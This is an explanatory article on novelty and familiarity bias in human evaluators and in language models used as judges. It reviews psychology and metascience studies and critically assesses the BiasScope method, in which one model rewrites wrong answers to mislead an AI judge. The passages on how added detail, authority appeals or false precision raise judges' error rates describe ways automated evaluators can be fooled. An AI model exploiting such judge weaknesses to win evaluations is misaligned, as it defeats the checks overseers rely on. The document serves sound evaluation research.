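# Novelty bias in human and AI judges: overrating unfamiliar information, and how to detect it

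## What is novelty bias in a judge, and what counts as novel?

Novelty bias is the tendency of an evaluator, human or automated, to rate new or unusual content above familiar content of equal quality. Suppose someone asks why the Earth has seasons and gets two replies. The first is the familiar, correct explanation that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere receives more direct sunlight for part of the year. The second wrongly attributes the seasons to a yearly pulse of heat from the Earth's core, which reaches the northern hemisphere in June and the southern in December. A judge with a novelty bias gives the second reply some credit merely for being unusual, and if that credit is large enough, the judge rates it above the correct one.

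Familiarity bias is the opposite tendency. A third reply, that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, is wrong but widespread. A judge with familiarity bias gives it credit for resembling what people usually say.

Logicians have long called the mistake in the first case the appeal to novelty, or *argumentum ad novitatem*, which infers that a claim is true or a proposal better because it is new. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "novelty bias" for automated judges, listing a tendency to "overvalue new or unusual information" among the faults its automated search found. The list also includes familiarity bias.

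### AI judges and the errors they make

An AI judge is a language model that scores, compares or ranks content, usually text that another model has written. Using a model this way is also called LLM-as-a-judge. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the method is appealing because expert assessment is thorough but costly and hard to scale, while older automatic metrics mostly count overlapping words. In pointwise judging, the model sees one item and returns a score, often from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it sees two items and picks the better one, though sometimes it can declare a tie.

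Whether a judge scores replies separately or compares them in pairs matters when the effect under study may be small. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested both formats on the same 403 pairs of replies, with five AI judges deciding how appropriately each reply used what was known about the user. When the judges scored each reply alone from 1 to 5, the right reply got the higher score in 63.0% of pairs, and 35.9% of pairs tied. When they saw both replies together, accuracy rose to 89.0%. Tied scores could hide a slight novelty bias in the same way, and making the judge choose could reveal it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) likewise calls "which of these two is better" a "far better conditioned question" than a request for a score. However, some judges favour whichever answer is in a particular position, so the usual precaution is to show each pair in both orders and average the results.

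Most of a judge's errors are not biases. Lai and colleagues reserve the word for "systematic, non-random tendencies", and *Bias in the Loop* (2026), which audits AI judges of software, reserves it for verdicts that shift because of irrelevant cues. Collecting more data averages out random error but not bias. If a judge's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, and it also adds half a point to anything unusual, the random error in its average score over 100 unusual answers is about 0.2 points. Over 10,000 answers the random error falls to 0.02, but the half-point bias remains.

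*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this by splitting the variance of a benchmark score into parts due to the questions, chance in the writing of the answers, and the identity of the judge, plus a residual. More questions and answers reduce the noise, but only more judges reduce the part due to the judge. Even a full panel's average includes any bias that all its members share, and disagreement among them can't reveal it. A preference for novelty common to all current models would be such a bias.

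Novelty bias does the most damage in comparisons. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers a judge that compares an old version of a system with a new one. If the judge is equally inaccurate on both, its errors only rescale the difference between them. If its accuracy differs between the versions, its errors also add a distortion, which can be estimated or bounded only with human labels from both. Novelty bias adds such a distortion whenever the new version writes more unusual answers than the old, and the distortion then looks like an improvement in the system.

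### Five senses of "novel"

The word "novel" covers at least five properties, and a judge may respond to one of them and not to the rest.

The simplest kind is labelled novelty, where a date or a tag such as "new finding, 2026" marks content as new without changing it. For example, someone could put that tag above the axial-tilt reply.

Statistical surprise is a property of a text's wording. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) measures it with a surprise score. A language model, called the reader, receives the text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The score is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, measured in nats, and a higher score means a less predictable text. The table shows this calculation for two three-word answers to the question about the seasons, with −ln p in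 brackets. The probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Answer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Surprise score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Earth's axial tilt" | 0.5 (0.69) | 0.25 (1.39) | 0.8 (0.22) | 0.77 | 2.15 |
| "Earth's core pulse" | 0.5 (0.69) | 0.02 (3.91) | 0.01 (4.61) | 3.07 | 21.5 |

Perplexity, the more common measure, is the exponential of the surprise score. Both can be misleadingly high for short texts, because the opening tokens of any text are hard to predict before the subject is clear, and a short text has few later tokens to bring down the average. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that the one-word story "Silence" scored 6.2 nats when they scored it alone. They now place the writing prompt before each story and average over only the story's tokens.

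A surprise score measures only token probabilities, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) cautions. It does not measure whether a statement is true. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove for a broad class of language models that if a model predicts even one sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it predicts wrongly despite giving it very low perplexity.

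Content can also be unfamiliar to a particular judge. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve models for internal signs of familiarity with 1,440 Polish people, places and other entities. In the two model families adapted to Polish, the signal rose with the fame of the entity (rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57). In the two general families it hardly did (at most 0.11), although these too could tell real names from invented ones. The same sentence about a minor Polish athlete may therefore be familiar to one judge and unfamiliar to another. Familiarity also differs from knowledge. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that even the smallest model had an internal signal of which athletes it had encountered before, yet under the strictest marking it answered correctly about none of 42 such athletes, while the largest answered correctly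 about 19.

A claim may instead contradict what the judge believes, which for a model means the answer it gives from its training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave AI judges a reference answer to mark against, then swapped it for a different one. The judges often marked by their stored knowledge instead of the new reference. This problem almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with that knowledge, so the judges were able to follow the procedure when the two didn't conflict.

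A work is original if experts in the field would judge that it differs in substance from prior work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) describes philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to their creator and ideas that are new in all of history. Newton's calculus would have been new to Newton even if Leibniz had invented it first. Originality here means the historical kind, which nobody can establish by consulting only one person or one model.

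Novelty and surprise often occur together, and *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) shows how psychologists and neuroscientists have treated them as one. In that paper, something is novel when memory holds nothing close to it, and surprising when it violates a prediction. A driver who has just pressed the unlock button and finds the car door locked is surprised by something entirely familiar. An event that happened once, years ago, may be very improbable and still be vividly remembered. *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising* (Goebel, Susmann and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that varied novelty and contradiction separately. The researchers gave participants an initial belief on an unfamiliar topic, such as whether risk-takers make good firefighters, then showed them further information that either supported or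 contradicted it, and that they either had or had not seen before. Contradiction raised surprise in both experiments. Prior exposure made no measurable difference to surprise, but this result is weak because participants did not register the manipulation of novelty.

The same distinctions apply to text that an AI judge reads. The claim that summer happens because the Earth is closer to the Sun is predictable and familiar, but it contradicts what any competent judge has learned. An explanation of axial tilt written as a sea shanty would have a high surprise score but contain no original ideas. A new theorem in textbook prose would be original but have a low surprise score. The population of a small village can be unfamiliar without contradicting anything the judge has learned.

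### Equal quality, and who decides what quality is

An experimenter can define novelty bias as the change in a judge's verdict when content becomes more novel but its quality stays the same. In pointwise judging, this is the average score of the novel version minus that of the plain version. In pairwise judging, it is the rate at which the judge picks the novel version, averaged over both presentation orders, minus one half. A positive value is novelty bias and a negative value is familiarity bias.

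By this standard, a win for the core-pulse reply is weak evidence of novelty bias, because the judge may know no astronomy or may have preferred the longer answer. Stronger evidence would be a judge favoring the unusual explanation of the seasons over a conventional one when both are correct, or a wrong reply winning more often after someone makes it more unusual without making it more accurate.

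How much a judge should reward novelty depends on the question it is asked. Novelty should count for nothing in a test of factual accuracy, but it should count in a test of creativity, because the standard definition in psychology requires a creative product to be both new and valuable, meaning useful, effective or fitting. The requirement of value excludes a random string of letters and what Kant called "original nonsense". Some philosophers reject that requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Alison Hills and Alexander Bird that an elaborate torture device could be creative even if it failed as a method of torture. On either view, novelty is part of creativity, so a judge of creativity is right to pick the more novel of two equally good stories. It is biased only if it gives novelty more weight than the question warrants, and someone has to set that weight,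 for instance by using the weight that expert readers give novelty.

Expert readers look for more than novelty when they judge whether writing is creative. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 8,618 annotations from 26 professional writers on expressions in fiction by people and by language models. An expression counted as creative if the writer found it original, sensible in itself and fitting in its context. The researchers also measured how rare each expression's word sequences were in very large collections of training text. Rarer expressions were more likely to be judged creative, but the writers still judged those in the rarest quarter not creative about 91% of the time. One expression they rejected, by GPT-5, has blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". A quarter of the creative expressions were less rare than average, including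 "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers." A judge that rewarded wording just for being rare would agree with these writers slightly more often than chance but would still be wrong most of the time.

Many real prompts call for a mix of accuracy and creativity. For example, a judge asked which of two research proposals is "better" isn't told how much originality should count. Without that instruction, we can't tell how much of a preference for the more unusual proposal is bias.

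### More attention, less belief

There is a reasonable argument for paying special attention to surprising claims. In information theory, the information in an event is −log p, where p is its probability, so we learn more from less probable events. A surprising claim that turns out to be true also changes what people think and do more than a true commonplace does. But the low probability that makes a surprising claim informative is also a reason to doubt it.

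Suppose a source passes on 90% of the true claims that reach it and 10% of the false ones. If half of 1,000 ordinary claims are true, the source passes on 450 true ones and 50 false ones, so an ordinary claim from it is 90% likely to be true. If only 50 of 1,000 surprising claims are true, the source passes on 45 of those and 95 of the 950 false ones, so a surprising claim from it is 45/140, or 32%, likely to be true.

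Now suppose there is time for a decisive check of one claim. The expected information from a check is the uncertainty it removes, which is 0.47 bits for the ordinary claim and 0.91 bits for the surprising one. The surprising claim is therefore the better one to check, even though the ordinary claim is more likely to be true. A judge goes wrong when it treats a reason to check a claim as a reason to believe it, and gives the claim a higher mark for accuracy because it would be important if true.

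The argument for paying attention to surprising claims also has limits. If only one such claim in 10,000 were true, checking one would yield only about 0.0015 bits of information, because the answer would almost certainly be no. Checking the core-pulse theory would be similarly uninformative. Barto and colleagues cite the standard example of a television screen full of static, where each frame is extremely improbable but teaches the viewer nothing.

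The same arithmetic complicates the definition of familiarity bias. Suppose this source makes one ordinary claim and one surprising claim, and both are true. A well-calibrated judge that cannot check them will give the ordinary claim a 90% chance of being true and the surprising one 32%. Because the claims are equally accurate, the definition above counts this as familiarity bias, even though the judge reasoned correctly from what it had. Some preference for the familiar is therefore reasonable when a judge cannot verify claims, but the same reasoning does not justify a preference for the novel in a test of accuracy.

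### Liking novelty and recognising it

A judge may also reward the wrong item because it is mistaken about what is new. Suppose a contest for original research ideas awards its prize to a thirty-year-old idea in new vocabulary. The judge may have given novelty too much weight relative to merit, or it may have weighed the two as the rules required but mistaken an old idea for a new one, as AI judges are known to do. Changing the weights would correct the first fault, while the second requires giving the judge access to the earlier work. An experimenter can tell the two faults apart by asking the judge to rate novelty separately from its verdict and comparing that rating with the experts'. A judge that assumes an idea is new because it is unfamiliar will overrate unfamiliar work even if it doesn't give novelty too much weight.

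## Do people overrate new and surprising information?

People often share and cite surprising claims more than ordinary ones, but they also believe a statement more readily when they have seen it before. Experiments have shown this effect on belief by changing only how familiar a statement was. The evidence on sharing and citation comes mostly from studies that measured novelty in existing content, where novel and familiar items differ in many other ways. The evidence that familiarity biases people's judgments of truth is therefore stronger than the evidence for any novelty bias.

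### Novelty and the spread of false news

The best-known evidence that novelty attracts people comes from Twitter. In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral traced about 126,000 retweet chains from 2006 to 2017, each starting with a claim that fact-checking organisations had rated true, false or mixed. The largest 1% of false chains routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a falsehood than a truth, even after the researchers controlled for the original poster's follower count, activity, account age and verified status.

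To see whether novelty might explain the difference, the researchers sampled about 5,000 users who had spread rumours and about 25,000 tweets those users had been exposed to in the 60 days before retweeting a rumour. They used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, to represent each tweet as a mixture of 200 topics. They then measured how much each rumour's mixture differed from those of the earlier tweets.

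One of their three measures was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, usually defined as the sum over topics of p ln(p/q), where p is a topic's share of the rumour and q is its share of the earlier tweets. If the earlier tweets in a user's feed are 90% about football and 10% about politics, a tweet entirely about politics scores ln(1/0.1), or 2.30, and one entirely about football scores ln(1/0.9), or 0.11.

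False rumours were much more novel than true ones on all three measures. On the Kullback-Leibler measure, the cumulative distributions for true and false rumours were up to 43 percentage points apart. Replies to false rumours also used more words associated with surprise, though that gap was about half as large.

However, this measure of novelty mostly detects a change of subject. In the football example, a true but dull report on a parliamentary committee would score higher than an outlandish lie about a goalkeeper. The measure comes closest to unfamiliarity for a particular reader, and it doesn't show whether a claim contradicted anything the reader believed.

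True and false rumours also differ in much more than novelty. Vosoughi and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to retweet novel information, but say they cannot claim that novelty causes retweets. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media* offers a rival explanation for the same Twitter data. It also reports that the 126,301 chains came from only 2,448 separate rumours. Vosoughi and colleagues allowed for this by treating chains about the same rumour as related when they calculated their margins of error.

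Fact-checkers may also choose unusual falsehoods to investigate, so the researchers had three students check rumours that no fact-checking organisation had covered. Across these rumours' 13,240 chains, falsehoods again spread further. This makes the difference in spread more credible, but it doesn't show whether novelty caused it.

### Sharing a claim without believing it

A retweet also doesn't show that the user believed the claim. People may share a doubtful claim because it would be interesting if it were true, a quality psychologists call "interestingness-if-true". In three preregistered experiments, 904 participants rated true and fake news items for accuracy, interestingness-if-true, and how likely they were to share them. They rated the fake items as less accurate but more interesting if true. They were more willing to share items they rated higher on either quality, and overall they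 were more willing to share the true items than the fake ones.

These participants could mostly tell which news was doubtful, so their interest in fake news did not come from finding it more believable. Suppose people decide what to share by multiplying the probability that a claim is true by how interesting it would be if true. An ordinary claim with a 90% chance of being true and an interest of 1 scores 0.9. A surprising claim with a 32% chance and an interest of 4 scores 1.28, so people would share it more despite correctly thinking it less likely. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether they also share their doubts.

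Holistic News describes four experiments in which researchers at the University of Western Australia and the University of Melbourne compared messages built on true information with messages built on falsehoods, all meant to persuade readers and attract attention. Readers found the true messages more interesting and were more willing to share them. Selection may explain the contrast with Twitter. Few people bother to invent or repeat a boring lie, whereas true news includes a great deal of routine information. If so, the false rumours in circulation are more novel than the true ones because dull falsehoods are rarely invented or repeated, and falsehood itself adds no appeal.

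### Surprising findings in science

Scientific publishing offers a higher-stakes test, because researchers can repeat a study to see whether its result holds up. The Open Science Collaboration, in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. The original studies reported statistically significant results 97% of the time, but only 36% of the replications found a significant effect in the same direction. The average effect in the replications was about half the original average.

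More surprising original effects were less likely to replicate. The rank correlation between rated surprise and a significant replication was −0.24, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation was negative for all five of the project's measures of success, but much weaker for some. The project tested 13 characteristics of the studies against those five measures, which made 65 correlations, and described the analyses as exploratory. The strength of the original statistical evidence predicted success somewhat better than surprise did.

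This result doesn't show that psychologists overrate surprise, because surprising findings should replicate less often even if nobody favours them. Suppose that researchers test many hypotheses, that their studies detect 80% of real effects, and that 5% of false hypotheses produce a significant result by chance. If half the hypotheses are true, 94% of the significant results will be real. If only 10% are true, as might be the case for surprising hypotheses, 64% will be real. Surprising findings will therefore be less reliable if journals apply the same statistical threshold to all findings. To make them equally reliable, journals would have to lower the threshold for surprising findings from 5% to about 0.6%.

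Readers seem to make some allowance for this. In one experiment, 112 online workers read about four psychology studies, and the more a result surprised them, the less likely they thought it was to replicate. Researchers can also forecast replications fairly well. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes two methods of collecting human predictions across the social and behavioural sciences, which were right at best 76% and 78% of the time, and three automated methods, which were not consistently effective. In the same programme, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) found that 49% of 164 papers replicated, so always giving the same forecast would have been right about half the time on those papers.

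Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, propose that journals publish many findings that experts doubt because reviewers and editors accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. They studied 80 papers from three replication projects, which covered psychology, economics, and social science published in *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded. (The paper's phrase "cited 153 times less" refers to this difference, not a ratio.) Papers that experts had expected to fail also received more citations.

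This is suggestive, but Serra-Garcia and Gneezy did not measure how interesting or surprising the findings were. They assumed that more heavily cited papers were more interesting, and they had no data on the papers that journals rejected. They acknowledge that they cannot test whether journals accepted the papers because they were interesting. The result also depends on the field. The citation gap was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, and in the psychology project alone it was small and not statistically significant. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that citations do not predict replicability.

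Failed replications seem to reduce a paper's citations only modestly, if at all. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in the citation gap between papers that failed to replicate and papers that replicated after the replication results appeared, and only 12% of later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, found a decline in a larger sample of 228 failed papers. After the failed replications, the papers averaged 20.8 citations a year, 14% fewer than the 24.1 expected from the usual rise and fall in citations after publication. Other criticism of the same papers may account for part of that drop. Even if the failed replications caused all of it, the papers kept most of their expected citations despite strong evidence against their findings. This would be true of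 familiar findings as well as surprising ones, so it is weak evidence of a preference for novelty.

### Repetition makes statements more believable

The clearest evidence for the opposite bias is the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977), students rated plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and the rest were new each time. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of the new ones did not show the same rise.

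Repetition can be good evidence when several independent sources make the same claim. Here it was no evidence, because the same experimenters had shown the students the same sentence again. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised the truth ratings of false statements even when participants knew the relevant fact. One such statement was that the short pleated skirt worn by Scots is called a sari.

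These experiments fit the definition of familiarity bias more closely than any of the studies above. When researchers choose at random which statements to repeat, the repeated and new statements are of equal quality on average, so a difference in ratings must come from the repetition. The effect is modest, about half a point out of seven in the first experiment, and it doesn't mean that people believe whatever they hear twice. It also concerns exposure to a particular sentence, so someone could find a statement more credible the second time and still welcome an unfamiliar theory.

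### Creative ideas, grant proposals and journal papers

There is also evidence that people resist novelty when judging how promising an idea is, rather than whether a statement is true. In *The Bias Against Creativity*, Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2012) ran two experiments on how uncertainty affects people's view of creative ideas. In the first, they made some participants uncertain by telling them they might receive extra money in a lottery. These participants still said they valued creativity, but in a test of how quickly people pair words, they associated unpleasant words such as "vomit" more readily with creativity than with practicality.

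In the second experiment, participants wrote in support of the claim that every problem has more than one correct solution, or the claim that it has only one. Arguing for a single solution was meant to make people less tolerant of uncertainty. Participants then assessed an idea for a running shoe whose fabric changed thickness to cool the foot and prevent blisters. Those who had argued for a single solution rated the shoe as less creative.

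The title claims more than this experiment can support. Everyone assessed the same shoe, so the experiment varied the judges' state of mind, not the novelty of the idea. It didn't show that people would prefer an ordinary shoe of equal merit. The participants may also have simply failed to recognise creativity, since their rating of how creative the shoe was is what changed.

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied real funding decisions by randomly assigning 142 researchers to evaluate 15 medical research proposals each, from a pool of 150. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its subject keywords had never appeared together in the published literature. The most novel proposals received lower scores. Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, so they weren't simply favoring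 familiar topics.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the novel proposals scored badly because they went to the strictest evaluators. But novelty itself wasn't random, and the most novel proposals may also have been less feasible, which would justify lower scores. To call the lower scores a bias, we would need to know how the proposals would have turned out, including the unfunded ones.

Journals, by contrast, appear to favour novel work. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, examined 20,538 submissions to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 to 47 physics journals. They rated a manuscript as more novel if its reference list combined journals that are rarely cited together. Manuscripts in the most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those in the least novel fifth. Editors favoured novel manuscripts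 even when reviewers' recommendations were similar.

The same study found an even larger advantage for conventionality: the most conventional fifth of manuscripts were 16.3 points more likely to be accepted than the least conventional fifth. It measured conventionality by how typical a manuscript's median combination of references was, and novelty by its most unusual combinations, so a manuscript could score highly on both. Journals apparently favour recognisable work with an unusual element. The study is observational, and editors may have been selecting for merit, since the more novel of the accepted manuscripts later attracted more citations. This explanation assumes that citations are a fair measure of merit.

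Some journals also favor new results in a cruder way, by being reluctant to publish replications. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* cites an earlier survey in which 54% of social science reviewers preferred to publish studies with new findings. Another study found that only 1% of the papers in 100 high-impact journals were replications. But the count depends heavily on the definition of a replication. One analysis of a leading social psychology journal in 1993 classed 33 of 42 papers as replications because it included those that tested an old idea with a new method. A low count can also mean that researchers submit few replications, perhaps because they expect journals to reject them.

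Editors can reasonably reject a tenth confirmation of a well-established result because readers learn more from a new finding. But if about half of first replications fail, editors who reject one as old news are treating a published claim as settled when it is still uncertain. A decisive test of a claim with a 49% chance of being true would yield almost one bit of information, the most that any yes-or-no question can yield, although real replications are less decisive.

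### Does novelty raise interest while lowering belief?

Novelty may make people more likely to notice a claim, share it and think it important, but less likely to believe it or pay for work based on it. This would reconcile these results, and the table shows how each study could help test it.

| Study | Did researchers manipulate novelty? | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vosoughi and colleagues | No, they compared topics with earlier tweets | Retweeting | False rumours were more novel and spread further |
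| Interestingness-if-true experiments | No, participants rated interest | Willingness to share | More interesting items did better |
| Open Science Collaboration | No, it used ratings of surprise | Successful replication | Surprising findings did worse |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | No, they inferred interest from citations | Citations | Findings that failed to replicate had more |
| Hasher and colleagues | Yes, by repeating statements | Belief | Familiar statements did better |
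| Mueller and colleagues | No, they manipulated uncertainty | Rated creativity | Uncertainty lowered the rating |
| Boudreau and colleagues | No, they counted new keyword pairs | Grant scores | The most novel proposals did worse |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | No, they measured unusual references | Acceptance by journals | Novel manuscripts did better |

The interestingness-if-true experiments support the idea most directly, because the same people judged both accuracy and interest. As the idea predicts, they rated fake news less accurate but more interesting. The citation results also fit if experts doubted the findings that later attracted the most citations. But most of the apparent support comes from comparing studies that used different people, materials and measures of novelty. Twitter users and grant reviewers could have responded differently for many reasons besides the difference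 between sharing and funding.

Experiments on sharing also contradict the simple claim that people overrate new information. Vellani, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*, repeated only some statements in two experiments with 260 participants. People were more willing to share the repeated statements, and the researchers attributed this to repetition making them seem more accurate. Goebel and colleagues likewise found that participants most readily shared information that agreed with the belief they had been given.

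The model of sharing as probability multiplied by interest is consistent with these results. Repeating a statement makes it seem more likely, so people will share it more if its interest stays about the same. A surprising claim is more interesting but seems less likely, so people will share it more only if the added interest outweighs the lost probability. For example, people would share a claim less than an ordinary one if it were twice as interesting but seemed a third as likely. But the model can explain almost any result after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to measure interest and apparent probability separately and use them to predict sharing before observing it.

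Even then, the model wouldn't explain why journals favoured novel manuscripts while grant reviewers marked down the most novel proposals. Both are high-stakes decisions that require a view on whether the work is sound. Reviewers may fear failure more than they dislike novelty. They have to judge a proposal before anyone has done the work, whereas a manuscript shows that an unusual approach has already produced results. The two studies also defined novelty differently, and *Cell* and its competitors may attract editors and authors who value it more. A direct test would present the same idea to comparable reviewers, once as a proposal and once as a finished paper, alongside a more conventional idea of similar merit.

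## How was novelty bias found in AI judges, and how strong is that evidence?

The suspicion that AI judges have novelty bias comes from BiasScope, an automated search for such faults that Lai and colleagues published in February 2026. One language model rewrites wrong answers to make them more tempting, a second model judges them, and the first then labels the second's mistakes. This process produced the label "novelty bias" for three small judges. But the published results don't include how much novelty swayed any of them, and a bias with no effect would have passed the test almost half the time. The results are therefore weak evidence that AI judges have novelty bias, though they are a good reason to look for it.

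### How the search works

Earlier studies mostly tested biases that researchers had already thought of. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, for example, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose 12 possible biases and measured each automatically. BiasScope looks for biases that nobody has listed in advance, but it needs some known ones to start from, and its initial list has seven. Four are preferences for answers with a certain length, position or emotional tone, or with appeals to authority. Two concern labels, such as the name of a famous model or a note that experts have polished the text. The last is a tendency to overlook bad reasoning when the conclusion is right.

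The search uses RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A model called the teacher rewrites the worse answer to include one of the biases on the list. It must keep the final conclusion word for word, and keep the length about the same unless the bias concerns length. For example, if the worse answer attributes the Earth's seasons to its distance from the Sun and the bias is deference to authority, the teacher might add that leading astronomers have long held this view.

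The judge then chooses between the rewritten answer and the unchanged better one. When it chooses wrongly, BiasScope asks it to explain its choice at greater length, on the theory that defending a mistake will reveal more of the faulty reasoning behind it. This step raised the number of biases found in one judge from 43 to 48 and in another from 25 to 27. The teacher reads the question, both answers and the judge's explanations, and decides whether a cognitive bias caused the mistake. If so, it names and defines the bias, then drops it if a similar one is already on the list.

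The search then tests each new candidate bias on a second benchmark, *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), which contains 620 pairs of answers on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. One answer in each pair is objectively correct and the other is subtly wrong. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers to carry the candidate bias, and the judge chooses again. If the judge's error rate is even slightly higher than on the original pairs, the candidate joins the list. The search repeats with the longer list until a round adds nothing new or the search reaches a set limit.

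### What the search found

Rewriting the wrong answers raised the error rate on JudgeBench by an average of 6.9 percentage points across the judges that Lai and colleagues tested, with the largest increase in mathematics. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the error rate rose from 43.4% to 48.1% overall and from 27.7% to 40.4% in mathematics. The researchers suggest that rewriting can do more harm in easier subjects because, when a question is too hard for a judge, its verdict is already close to random and a more tempting wrong answer hardly changes it. They also found fewer biases in stronger judges.

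The definition of novelty bias varies with the judge. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest judge, it is a preference for "novel or innovative solutions" over established ones that might work just as well or better. For Qwen3-8B, it also covers a preference for creative and unconventional ideas over practical solutions. For Mistral-7B, it extends to answers that are "elaborate or fantastical". The Mistral-7B definition came from a separate run that started with five social biases, such as gender and racial stereotypes, to test whether the starting list determined the outcome. The name therefore came up from two different starting lists, which counts slightly in its favour.

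Familiarity bias came up as often as novelty bias, with each appearing on three of the five judges' lists that are available. Familiarity bias is on the lists for Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The list for Qwen2.5-1.5B also includes novelty bias, as well as both a preference for simple explanations and a preference for complex ones.

The biases in these pairs could coexist. A judge could prefer inventive stories and textbook mathematics, and the definition of familiarity bias for Qwen2.5-1.5B does refer to techniques. But we should also expect contradictory names when a model explains mistakes after the fact. A judge that often errs will sometimes wrongly pick the more unusual answer and sometimes the more ordinary one. The teacher can call the first mistake novelty bias and the second familiarity bias, even if neither quality influenced the judge.

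Some names clearly describe a single mistake. The list for Mistral-7B includes speciesism, which the teacher diagnosed because the judge doubted that a pufferfish was qualified for public office. The list for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes "algorithm misidentification bias", after the judge mistook one method of finding prime numbers for another. We therefore can't conclude much from a name on these lists without knowing how much the judge's verdicts changed.

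That figure is missing for novelty bias. Lai and colleagues give a detailed breakdown for one of the three judges, Qwen3-8B. The table shows some rows from that breakdown.

| Bias | Errors on original pairs | Errors after rewriting | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration (more detail) | 36.7% | 46.8% | 10.1 |
| Accuracy (false precision) | 36.7% | 46.4% | 9.7 |
| Length | 36.7% | 43.5% | 6.8 |
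| Action (specific advice over caution) | 36.7% | 40.5% | 3.8 |
| Stereotype | 36.7% | 37.5% | 0.8 |
| Moral licensing (harmful advice with ethical caveats) | 36.7% | 37.1% | 0.4 |
| Novelty | not given | not given | not given |

The breakdown gives results for all but two of the 15 new biases that the search lists for this judge. The missing two are novelty and optimism. The list follows the order of the rounds in which the biases were found, and these two come last, after the only new bias from the third round, so they may be candidates from a fourth round. But the breakdown for that round contains only the error rate on the original pairs. Either the results were left out or the two candidates never passed the test. The slides from the study's conference presentation give no separate figure for novelty bias either.

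### A test that chance can pass

Even if novelty bias passed the test, that would be weak evidence, because any rise in errors was enough to pass. Moral licensing passed when the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, which is two or three more mistakes on 620 pairs.

A rate of 36.7% on 620 pairs has a standard error of about 1.9 points (the square root of 0.367 × 0.633 / 620), almost five times the rise. Because the judge was given the same questions both times, a better analysis would use only the pairs where its verdict changed. But even in the most favourable case, where three verdicts changed and all three became wrong, chance alone would produce that result one time in eight.

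The judge's results on the unaltered pairs support the same conclusion. BiasScope remeasured the judge's error rate on these pairs in each round and found 36.7%, 36.6%, 37.1% and 37.1%. Without any rewriting, the judge later made as many mistakes as it had when moral licensing qualified as a bias.

A rewrite that has no real effect will still raise the error rate about half the time, so if the teacher proposed 20 useless candidates, around ten would join the list, and more searching would add more. In another experiment, Lai and colleagues ran one round of the search on a quarter of a large dataset and then on all of it, and the number of biases found in Mistral-7B rose from 12 to 27. They conclude that richer data reveal more biases. This may be true, but the number would also rise if the extra data only gave the teacher more mistakes to name and more candidates to submit.

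This weakness matters only for small effects. The standard error of the difference between two independent rates of this size is about 2.8 points, so a rise of 10 points is too large to be chance. Seven of the 13 new biases with results for Qwen3-8B exceeded twice the standard error. But the larger biases resemble each other. Elaboration, explanation, "educational value" and "educational" bias all mean a preference for answers that explain more. The rewritten answers in this group did mislead the judge, so the strongest evidence is for a preference for detail. These results don't show whether novelty bias would fall between 0.4 and 10 points or below zero.

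### Novelty, length or polish

The teacher could have raised the error rate by accidentally correcting some of the wrong answers, which has nothing to do with the bias it was trying to add. Lai and colleagues had another model check whether the two answers in each pair reached the same conclusion. They did in 40 of 610 original pairs (6.6%) and 157 of 1,838 rewritten pairs (8.5%). The extra matching pairs would add a little over one percentage point to Qwen3-8B's measured error rate if it always chose the rewritten answer, and about a quarter of a point if it chose at random. Accidental corrections can't explain the large rises, but they might explain the smallest ones.

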